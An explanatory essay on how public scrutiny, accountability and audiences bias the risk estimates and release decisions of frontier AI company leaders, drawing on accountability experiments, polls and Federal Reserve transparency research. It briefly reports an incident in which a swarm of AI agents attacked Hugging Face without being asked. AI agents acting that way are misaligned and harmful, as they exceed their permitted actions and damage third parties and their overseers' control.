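# How public visibility and accountability pressure shape risk judgments by AI decision-makers

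## Risk judgments, audiences and what would count as bias

A risk judgment is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. At frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI models, a small number of people use such estimates to decide whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. Voters, officials, investors, rivals and the companies' own employees follow these decisions, and most of them would prefer one answer to another. Psychologists and economists have studied how this kind of scrutiny affects surgeons, central bankers, managers and forecasters. Scrutiny may also bias the people who run AI companies, in one direction or the other, which would affect many people who have no part in their decisions.

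### Who decides, and who watches

The decision-makers, called "AI leaders" here, are chief executives, board members and senior officials with a say in safety. The public does not choose them. In a television interview in November 2025, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, adding that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

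Companies have to judge risk before and after they release a model, although release gets most of the attention. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers judgments about whether precautions are good enough at several stages: research, when the company keeps a model inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment); internal deployment, when its own staff use the model; external deployment; and the response to incidents, including what to disclose. Training requires a similar judgment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Outsiders notice a release at once, but they seldom learn of a decision to continue a training run unless the company tells them.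 Public pressure therefore probably affects decisions about release more than decisions about training, and there is no reason to expect the danger to be distributed the same way.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Most Democrats (76%) and a smaller majority of Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

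Poll answers shift with the wording, so a single poll can mislead. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) therefore compares five surveys, all based on random samples. Wording did affect the results, as 37% of respondents chose a middle answer when the polling organisation Pew offered one, but the negative side was larger in every survey. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That seems fair, but being "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen is not a probability estimate, so an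 AI leader could not learn from these surveys how likely the public thinks a disaster is.

Other audiences push against restraint. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note that President Trump has opposed a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage, even as heads of frontier companies call for one. Investors are another audience. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Amodei, argued for restraint. According to Rogelberg, Amodei has spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Rogelberg also describes the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic who complained in a parting letter of constant pressure inside the company "to set aside what matters most".

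Potential recruits are another audience for AI companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those firms then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is a chief executive's flattering account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. Outside assessors are a newer audience. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that now evaluate its models and safeguards from within.

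What these audiences reward also changes over time. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes 2023 and 2024 as a peak of worry about AI, when some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and made a backlash inevitable. A leader could gain approval for a warning one year and lose approval for the same warning the next, even if the evidence had not changed.

### Belief, statement and decision

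Pressure can change a leader's private belief about the probability of harm, their public statements about that risk, or their decision to train, release, delay or disclose. Accounts of AI companies often fail to distinguish these three. A leader may believe one thing and say another. A leader may also hold and state the same view throughout, yet act differently because somebody with power has asked.

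OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 looks like a case of the last sort. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the launch over cybersecurity concerns, the first time the US government had made such a request of an American AI company before a launch. The request came out of conversations with the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology. Altman told staff that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer". McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, adds that an executive order had already asked certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review. OpenAI complied with the request, as ABC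 News reported on 26 June in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

The decision changed, but the public statement did not change to match it. When OpenAI announced the model, it said that limited release was a temporary measure and should not become normal practice, according to *奥特曼回应GPT‑5.6发布受限* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news portal. Altman wrote that he did not object to large-scale safety testing but disliked the government picking the customers.

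It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's estimate of the danger changed. A government testing centre had been reviewing the model, and officials may have told OpenAI something that raised its estimate. But if OpenAI had come to think the model too dangerous for wide release, it would have had little reason to complain about the restriction. More likely, the request changed what OpenAI did and left its estimate roughly where it was. The complaint may also have been shaped by its audience, since customers were waiting for the model.

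### Accountability and its relatives

Researchers use "accountability" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, where holding someone accountable mostly means finding someone to blame. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for US intelligence agencies, break it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, treat it as a person's expectation that an audience may evaluate their decision, ask for an explanation, and reward or punish them accordingly, whether or not the evaluation ever takes place.

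Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgments or actions to an audience, with consequences. An audience is anyone whose approval or blame the decision-maker expects and cares about. Because accountability depends on what a person expects, formal rules are a poor guide to how accountable that person feels. A chief executive with no legal duty to explain a release may still dread the reaction of engineers who could quit. Another who must send a regulator a yearly report may feel no pressure because they have noticed that nobody reads it.

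Visibility, as distinct from accountability, is the extent to which outsiders can see a judgment, the reasons for it or its results. A confidential filing with a regulator who can impose fines creates accountability with little public visibility. A blog post about a risk estimate is visible, but it may create hardly any accountability if no reader can impose consequences on the company. Social approval is how an audience feels about a person now, whereas reputation is what it has concluded about that person's competence and character from their record. A leader who delays a popular product loses approval today but may gain a better reputation if later events show that the delay was justified.

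What the audience judges also matters. Under outcome accountability people answer for results alone, and under process accountability they answer for how they reached a decision, whatever the result. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that most real systems mix the two. The case for judging process is that results depend partly on luck. If two AI leaders each release a model with a 3% chance of causing serious harm, one after months of tests and the other after a glance at a summary, most likely neither model will cause any. An audience that looks only at results will then think equally well of both leaders.

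People can also game results. Tetlock and Mellers recall that division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services. They also note that a sound warning can look false because people acted on it, which is an especially serious problem for safety decisions. Their example, which is still disputed, is the preparation for the Y2K computer bug. Similarly, if a delay prevents an AI accident, there is no accident to show that the delay was needed.

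The case for judging outcomes is that following a process can become a formality. A company can fill in every form and hold every meeting without finding out whether its model is dangerous. Patil and colleagues warn that when everyone knows which procedures count as respectable, people may follow even defective ones because they are easy to defend.

### Bias, information and feasibility

Audience bias is the difference between the judgment a person makes before an audience and the one the same person would make on the same evidence without an audience. The audience may change what the person believes or only what they say. Tetlock and Mellers draw a similar distinction between how people actually think and what they say they think. Because the comparison is with the person's own unwatched judgment, which may be wrong, an audience can bias a judgment and still move it closer to the truth.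 Experiments can test how people respond to accountability and when it improves their thinking, but nobody can observe the judgment a particular chief executive would have made unwatched on a particular day.

That second feature makes real cases hard to judge. Suppose an AI leader plays down a danger in spring, the public grows angry in summer, and by autumn the leader calls the danger serious. The leader may have given in to pressure, but may also have learned something from the outcry, because some of the people who raise the alarm work at these companies and know things their superiors do not. Suppose the leader first put the chance of harm at 3%, and such an outcry is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the leader should raise the estimate to about 5.8%. If the same outcry follows every release, safe or not, the leader should leave the estimate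 at 3%.

Sometimes the outcry and the change of mind have a common cause, such as an accident that alarms everybody. An outcry can also change what is feasible. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals. If public anger makes it likely that the rivals will have to slow down too, the company loses less ground by delaying, and its leader can reasonably choose to delay without revising any estimate of the danger.

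When four AI leaders endorsed slowing down on a single day in September 2026, all of these explanations were possible. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense to him in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks he had in mind. He gives two reasons for changing his view. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

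The dates lend this some support. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* appeared on 18 August, several weeks before Amodei's essay, and it already cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. So the evidence had changed, and companies had said so before the endorsements. But the reasons Amodei gave in his essay were also public statements, and he chose them for readers. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. If a wish to protect that lead played a part, that would be self-interest, which can influence a decision even without an audience.

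Dated risk estimates that leaders wrote down before the public reaction began would help separate the effect of new information from the effect of pressure, but companies mostly keep these private. Without them, one can watch whether leaders' judgments shift again once the anger fades, since a change based on new information should last.

### Two illustrative models

The two models below use simple arithmetic and invented numbers to illustrate the effects of pressure. Nobody has fitted them to the behaviour of real executives.

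Take a public statement first. Let p be the risk the speaker privately believes in, a the risk the audience thinks right, and w the weight the speaker gives to agreeing with the audience relative to honesty. If the discomfort of a stated risk r grows with the square of its distance from each view, the speaker minimises (r − p)² + w(r − a)², and the answer is

r = (p + wa)/(1 + w).

If a speaker believes the risk is 10%, its audience believes it is 2%, and the audience's view has a weight of 1, the speaker states a risk of 6%. If the audience's view were 40%, the same speaker would state 25%. An outsider who hears "6%" cannot tell this speaker from a frank one who believes 6%. A statement that matches the speaker's belief doesn't prove independence either. With two audiences of equal weight, one at 2% and the other at 18%, the speaker would state exactly 10% because the two influences cancel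 out.

The other model concerns a decision to delay a release. Let H be the harm if things go wrong and C the cost of delay, and assume for simplicity that delay prevents the harm. Audiences add two penalties: blame b if the company releases and harm follows, and blame d if it delays when release would have been safe. Release then has an expected cost of p(H + b), and delay costs C + (1 − p)d. Delay is the cheaper choice when

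p > (C + d)/(H + b + d).

If H = 100 and C = 5, a leader who faces neither kind of blame delays when the risk exceeds 5%. Blame for needless delay alone, with d = 5, raises the threshold to about 9.5%, so a leader who believes the risk is 7% now releases the model instead of holding it back. Blame for harm alone, with b = 100, lowers the threshold to 2.5%, so a leader who believes the risk is 3% now holds the model back. In both cases, blame changes the leader's decision but not the leader's belief about the risk. Feasibility affects the threshold through C. If rivals will also wait and C falls from 5 to 2, the threshold drops to 2% even without blame.

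The 5% benchmark is right for society only if H and C include everyone's losses. A leader who feels only half the harm, so that H is 50, would delay only if the risk were at least 10%. Blame of b = 50 would correct this by bringing the threshold back to 5%.

The two kinds of blame also differ greatly in how strongly they affect the decision. With H = 100 and C = 5, blame for needless delay cancels blame for harm when it is only one nineteenth as heavy. At a risk of 5%, release would have turned out well nineteen times in twenty, so a leader who delays expects to be blamed for needless delay nearly every time, while a leader who releases is seldom blamed for harm. Scrutiny can therefore push an AI leader towards either recklessness or excess caution, and mild but regular complaints about delays can outweigh the prospect of public fury after a disaster.

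## Laboratory experiments on judging under accountability

A formula can represent an audience as a weight on a number or a penalty on a choice, but people who expect to explain themselves may also think differently. Psychologists have studied this in laboratories since at least the 1970s. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify their answers and promise the others anonymity. A systematic review by Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 accountability experiments.

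Researchers can measure the average audience bias by assigning people at random to watched and unwatched groups and taking the difference between the groups' average judgments. They can't measure the bias of a particular chief executive this way, because nobody can observe what that person would have concluded without an audience.

### Four issues and four audiences

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) told 325 participants that the study was about how people think about controversial policies. The four issues were affirmative action quotas, a freeze on nuclear weapons, capital punishment and whether the University of California should charge tuition. The participants were probably students, given the tuition question.

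The researchers promised one group that its answers would stay confidential and that another institution would analyse them. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a tape-recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this partner's views, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal or conservative. The researchers had some participants write down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and had others rate the policies first. All participants knew from the start whether they would have to talk to a partner and, if so, which kind.

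The ratings used seven-point scales such as "unfair" to "fair". Trained coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of an issue a person sees and how well the person connects them. A participant who called the death penalty barbaric and could not see why anyone disagreed scored 1. One torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a participant had to relate such considerations to each other, for example by supporting the penalty only for especially vicious crimes and only when guilt was beyond doubt.

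The table gives the average for each of the eight groups. Higher attitude scores are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

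Participants who wrote their thoughts first and knew their partner's views conformed, moving their stated views towards the partner's. Compared with the anonymous group, they were 0.69 points more liberal for a liberal partner and 0.43 points more conservative for a conservative one. If they had averaged their own view with the partner's, they would have moved further for the conservative, whose views were further from theirs. Tetlock and colleagues think the liberal mood among the participants made them reluctant to move right, which would mean they had a second audience in mind besides the partner.

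Participants who did not know their partner's views could not conform to them, and their ratings stayed close to those of the anonymous group. But their thoughts became more complex, averaging 2.05 against 1.56. This is pre-emptive self-criticism, in which people weigh objections in advance because they do not know the audience's view. The improvement was statistically clear but modest, since 2.05 is still well below the score for the person torn over the death penalty.

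Among participants who had already rated the policies, those who expected an audience had simpler and more one-sided thoughts than those who did not. Complexity fell from 1.64 with no audience to 1.39 with an unknown partner and 1.32 with a liberal one. The drop with a conservative partner was smaller and only just significant. These participants were engaged in defensive bolstering, or gathering reasons for a position they had already taken. Taking a position in private did not have this effect, because the anonymous group's thoughts were about as complex after rating as before. An audience alone did not have it either, since the unknown partner raised complexity by about half a point among people who had not yet taken a position.

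Complex thoughts are not necessarily accurate, and none of the four issues has a correct answer to check them against. Other experiments used tasks in which researchers can identify errors. Tetlock and colleagues cite work in which accountable people relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident when predicting how others would behave. Timing also mattered in this research. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarizes an earlier review by Tetlock, accountability improved how people handled the evidence in a murder trial only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence.

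### Changed minds or changed words

The participants who rated the policies first gave similar ratings whichever audience they expected, and the small differences were not statistically significant. They too knew whom they would be talking to and that this partner would see their ratings, so they had all the information they needed to choose agreeable answers. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform almost automatically, as an easy way to avoid an argument, whether or not they had had time to think.

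So the shift seems to have depended on thinking. The written thoughts support this. Participants with no audience listed an average of 1.75 liberal and 0.78 conservative thoughts per issue. Those expecting a liberal partner listed 2.00 and 0.49, and those expecting a conservative one listed 1.49 and 0.93. When the researchers controlled for these thoughts, the audience's effect on the ratings shrank but did not disappear. They interpreted the results as showing that people tried to see each issue as the partner would, and took on some of that view themselves.

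This is decent evidence that an audience can change more than what people say. But people expecting a recorded conversation may also use a page of notes to rehearse it, so the thoughts they list may partly be a draft of what they plan to say. The researchers also did not report asking participants again after the audience had gone. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that some people make "elastic-band shifts", adopting the audience's view and returning to their own once it has left. With only a single session, researchers cannot distinguish these people from those who have been persuaded.

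If the interpretation of Tetlock and colleagues is right, having time to reflect does not protect people's judgment from the influence of an audience whose views they know, and may even make them more likely to adopt those views. An AI leader who spends weeks preparing to face an angry public could come to share part of its estimate of the danger and report that estimate sincerely, so colleagues who looked for dishonesty would find none. The same could happen with investors who think the danger is exaggerated.

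### A drug that saves more people than it harms

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) studied a judgment closer to a life-and-death decision than opinions on tuition are. They asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market, and varied the risk of side effects, the size of the benefits, whether the drug was already on sale and whether participants felt accountable for their decision.

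Participants accepted the drug more readily when the expected benefits were larger and the risks were smaller. They tolerated risk least when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. If such a drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

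Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people a year and kill 100. If an official approves it, the families of the 100 can trace the deaths to that decision. If the official refuses, 1,000 people die of the disease they already had, and few of their families will blame the official. If the drug is already on sale, withdrawing it would attract more blame than keeping it, because 1,000 people who depend on it would lose their treatment. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to keep whatever is already in place, even though the drug saves and kills the same number of people in both cases. Heart surgeons face a similar asymmetry when they decide whether to operate on the sickest patients.

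Tetlock and Boettger attribute their results to loss aversion and blame avoidance, which reinforce each other. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Blame avoidance means choosing the option that is easiest to defend if things go wrong, even if it is not the best one. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) investigated a reported finding that accountability reduces loss aversion. In their first two experiments, accountability had no effect on loss aversion, whether people had to answer for their results or for how they decided. If accountability does not alter loss aversion, the extra caution of the accountable participants in the drug study probably came from fear of blame. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because the studies used different tasks.

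The accountable participants who delayed the decision or passed it on also thought about the problem in more complex ways. This casts doubt on the hope that pre-emptive self-criticism will lead to good decisions, since a person who can foresee every objection may find it harder to decide at all. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledge that whether such caution is an error depends on one's ethics. People who judge by the number of lives saved will call it a bias, but it may seem reasonable to those who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

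In a role-play called the Panalba case, participants act as managers of a company that already sells a harmful drug. *Social Irresponsibility in Management* reports that none of the 57 groups playing the case in its ordinary form were willing to take the drug off the market. Seventy-nine percent of the groups took active steps to prevent its removal, a decision that 97% of people who answered a questionnaire called irresponsible. This fits the idea that people defend the status quo, but the study attributes the participants' behaviour mainly to their role as managers. People who think they answer to a company's owners may reach a different decision from people who think they answer to patients.

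These results suggest that accountability should make AI leaders more cautious about releasing a new model than about keeping an existing one available. A model that nobody outside the company has used resembles the drug that is not yet on the market. Once millions of people rely on a model, withdrawing it leaves identifiable people worse off, so a leader who fears blame has a reason to keep it available even if new tests look bad. But this prediction depends on what the audience regards as normal. If customers and investors expect a new model every few months, a delay is the departure from the status quo that a leader must defend, and accountability could push the leader towards release.

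AI leaders can also put off decisions or pass them to others, for example by ordering more tests or asking a government agency to rule. More tests are worth waiting for if their results could change the decision, and asking an agency makes sense if it may know things the company does not. When neither is true, the leader is probably avoiding blame.

### Escalation before a sceptical board

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because one is responsible for choosing it. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw described it in a 1976 experiment, and in 1979 he and Fox tested what happens when the person's job is also at risk. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, a university handout by Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti, outlines the design. Business students played administrators who had to allocate further resources after their policy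 had gone badly. Fox and Staw varied how secure the administrators' jobs were and how much resistance the policy had met.

The students with insecure jobs and strong opposition put the most into the failing policy. Tetlock and colleagues describe the opposition as a sceptical board of directors and treat the result as defensive bolstering. An administrator in this position would have to admit that the board was right in order to stop, but further spending keeps open the chance of being proved right. The wish to look competent can therefore lead to a bad decision. Audiences may encourage such persistence, as Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti also describe a study in which people gave their highest ratings to an administrator who stuck to one course and eventually succeeded.

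In 1992, Simonson and Staw studied how to prevent escalation. They found that people who expected to answer for how they made their decision escalated less, while people who expected to answer for its results tended to escalate more. This finding became a standard argument for process accountability, cited by Patil and colleagues and by Tetlock and Mellers.

FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the study, a failed replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They found no effect when they kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as possible, or in a second experiment with a larger sample and a stronger form of accountability.

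Staw's original finding about personal responsibility is also in doubt. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* records one replication with mixed results and one failure. In the failed replication, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek and colleagues tested 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects rather than escalating their commitment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. That replication was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their analysis before collecting data.

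Fox and Staw used the same kind of task, so their result about sceptical boards also deserves caution. These failures do not rule out escalation by executives, who may lose their jobs if they abandon a project, whereas a student loses nothing by writing off an imaginary investment. But the laboratory evidence is too weak to support a confident prediction that an embattled AI leader will put more money into a failing safety method, or that judging the leader on process would prevent it. The evidence for defensive bolstering from the experiment on four political issues does not depend on these studies, but it concerns people's opinions rather than their spending.

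### When accountability improves judgment

In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking under fairly narrow conditions. People should learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion. They should not know what the audience thinks, but should believe that it is well informed, values accuracy and cares more about how they reach a judgment than about the judgment itself. The audience also needs a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not meet these conditions and do not improve judgment.

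Each condition removes an easier way of coping. People who do not know the audience's view cannot just adopt it, and people who have not yet taken a position have nothing to defend. Reasons that merely sound good are unlikely to satisfy a well-informed audience. Legitimacy matters because people who think an audience has no business influencing them may assert their views more strongly or stop making an effort. An AI leader who sees journalists or regulators as hostile and ignorant may respond to their questions the same way, even when the questions are good.

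Small differences in wording may have similar effects. Patil and colleagues point out that asking participants to "justify" their views differs from asking them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do", which treats them as people worth listening to. They suspect that participants in studies of process accountability often received the friendlier treatment, which could explain part of the apparent advantage of process accountability. They also note that these participants seldom knew which procedures the evaluator would approve of, whereas staff at a company with an official safety procedure do know. Forecasting tournaments, where questions eventually have answers, allow a better comparison of process and outcome accountability.

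The benefits of accountability also depend on the kind of mistake. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues found that participants gave their own essays less inflated grades when they expected to explain and defend those grades to another person. Tetlock and Mellers cite studies in which accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their hypothesis and gave better-calibrated probabilities (when a well-calibrated person gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen). These mistakes come largely from thinking too little about how one might be wrong, so extra thought helps.

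Other mistakes come from making too much of weak information, and extra thought can make these worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken a prediction that should be based on a few telling facts. Accountable participants diluted their predictions more than others did, presumably because they were trying to take everything into account. AI leaders base their decisions on reports that can run to hundreds of pages. If one test gives strong evidence that a model is dangerous and forty others have no bearing on that danger, a leader anxious to show that they considered everything may rate the danger lower than the one test justifies.

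Tetlock and Mellers mention another side effect, an indiscriminate aversion to ambiguity, meaning a preference for known odds over unknown ones. This could make an accountable leader reluctant to release a model with unfamiliar abilities. It could also give familiar threats more weight in a safety review, because a leader can defend a risk estimate for ordinary cyberattacks more easily than one for a kind of accident that has never happened.

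### From students to AI leaders

Participants in most of these studies had little to lose. In the experiment on four issues, those who expected an audience felt more nervous than the others (4.30 versus 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also reported having more fun. Higher stakes might make people think harder or become more defensive. Tetlock and colleagues warn against treating high stakes as just a stronger form of accountability. In one line of research, making a task more important worsened overconfidence, while accountability reduced it.

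AI leaders also seldom face an audience whose views are unknown. They can read polls, and investors and officials tell them directly what they want. Most of these leaders have spoken about AI risk for years, so on the main questions they resemble the participants who had already rated the policies. Those participants did not conform to their audience, but they thought less carefully once they expected to defend themselves. If this comparison holds, an AI leader with a long public record is more likely to look for arguments supporting their earlier statements than to follow a shift in public opinion. Leaders are more likely to conform on new questions, such as how dangerous an unfamiliar capability is, and most likely to engage in pre-emptive self-criticism when they must answer to someone whose opinion is hard to guess. The comparison is loose, since the laboratory participants had committed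 themselves only a few minutes earlier, by marking a questionnaire.

A leader who cannot agree with both investors and safety researchers may have to think through the conflict, much as people do when they don't know an audience's views. Tetlock told Beck that too many audiences can also produce "analysis paralysis". A leader could instead conform to the audience that matters most, or tell each audience something different. No experiment described here gave a participant two live audiences with opposite views, so there is little laboratory evidence about which of these responses to expect.

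It seems that accountability can harm the judgments of experienced people too. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. They first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The researchers varied how informative the data were and whether the staff expected to be accountable for their predictions.

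Accountability had opposite effects on the departments. Staff who managed client accounts or did research relied more on the data when they were accountable, while creative staff relied less on it. Each group favoured the kind of reasoning that its own superiors and colleagues respect. Accountable staff sensibly gave more weight to their own judgment when the data they received was uninformative, so they were not blindly partisan. But holding everyone accountable could make it harder for the agency to agree.

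AI companies contain similar divisions. Safety researchers may trust worrying results from artificial tests, while product managers may trust earlier models' good record in ordinary use. If a chief executive asks both groups to justify a risk estimate, each may rely more on the evidence its colleagues trust, and the two estimates may diverge even though neither group has learned anything new. The chief executive would do better to ask for the estimates before announcing who will review them, although that removes the incentive to think carefully beforehand.

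Accountability also made the advertising staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not those predictions were accurate. This finding may be the most relevant to AI companies. A board that questions its chief executive closely about a release will probably get a more confident answer as a result, but the added confidence is not evidence that the model is safe.

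## Central bankers and heart surgeons after their work was made public

Participants in accountability experiments usually face one stranger, once. But in the early 1990s, two groups of American professionals came under scrutiny that could affect their careers. The officials who set US interest rates learned that the public would be able to read their deliberations, and New York and Pennsylvania published heart surgeons' results, measured by how many of their patients died.

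### How the Federal Reserve's committee learned about its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year to set the target for a short-term interest rate. Its members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, who work in Washington, and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. All of them attend and speak, but only twelve can vote at a time. Alan Greenspan chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006, and it rarely if ever adopted a policy he opposed.

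Fed staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the recordings were not kept in any form afterwards, but staff had saved typed transcripts. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, recount how this came out. In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry at the Fed's secrecy, pressed it to become more open, and most members learned of the transcripts during a conference call on 15 October. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It did not formally extend the policy to future meetings until February 1995, but members could see from November 1993 that this was likely.

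Greenspan had warned Congress against publication. He said that members tried out half-formed ideas in meetings, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if they had to worry about outside readers.

The episode is a good natural experiment because the change surprised most members and did not come from their own concerns about how they deliberated. Many of the same people discussed the same subject before and after it. Members could hardly hope to move markets with remarks that traders would not read for five years, so if they changed what they said, they probably had their own reputations in mind.

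### Less dissent in the meeting

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested whether publication made members less willing to disagree. They used a record of the opinions individual members voiced at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, which reveals more than the official votes. An earlier version of the paper (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports that members became more reluctant to dissent, both on the interest rate and on the committee's "bias", its signal of where the rate might go next.

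In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) counted the dissents in the same data. They left out 1993 because it is unclear which members knew about the transcripts that year.

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Dissents voiced by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissents voiced by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
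| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Dissenting votes by regional presidents | 19 | 11 |

Voiced dissent fell from about 15% of opinions to about 8%. Swank and colleagues found little sign that the committee had less to argue about in the later years. In the second period it changed its interest rate ten times, compared with five in the first, and it departed more often from the direction it had signalled. A change of personnel is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall, because President Clinton appointed several new governors during these years.

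Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, checked the result over a much longer period, 1970 to 2008. After controlling for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds, they found that governors' rate of disagreement with the chair fell from 29% by about 10 percentage points. Presidents' rate fell by less than half as much.

Members who stop dissenting in a meeting may still disagree. Swank and colleagues argue that experts who care about their reputations want to hide disagreement, because competent people looking at the same economy should mostly reach the same conclusion. If outsiders can read a formal meeting's transcript, members have a reason to argue somewhere else first. Greenspan had predicted this. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later said that Greenspan discussed the coming decision with the governors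 at their own board meeting the day before. Meyer called those discussions "a much truer give-and-take". The regional presidents were not there, which could explain why the governors' dissents fell further than theirs.

Calomiris (2020) also thinks that members settle embarrassing disagreements by negotiating outside the meeting. Governors cast 208 of the committee's 449 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of the 76 from 1994 onwards.

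However, Meyer joined the board after the change, so this account cannot show that publication caused the discussions before meetings. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such discussions explain their results on how members spoke. When they left out every governor except Greenspan, the results became stronger. The presidents had less chance to settle matters beforehand, and they too behaved differently in the meeting.

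Official votes concealed disagreement even before 1993. Iaryczower and colleagues found that 22% of the recommendations members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, but only 7% of votes were dissents. Meade (2005) cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in the justices' private conferences and 9% in their official decisions. If an AI company's safety committee reports a unanimous vote, outsiders should not infer that its members agreed about the risk.

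### More preparation and fewer questions

Publication could also make members work harder, since outsiders would see how well they had prepared. Hansen and colleagues call this effect "discipline" and set out to measure it alongside conformity. In theory, both effects should be strongest for people whose reputations are still uncertain. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

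They therefore compared members with few years in the Federal Reserve system to those with many, and looked at how the difference between the two groups changed after November 1993. Anything that affected everyone equally, such as a recession, drops out of this comparison. The main sample was the 19 members serving at the time of the change, whom they followed for roughly four years before and after it.

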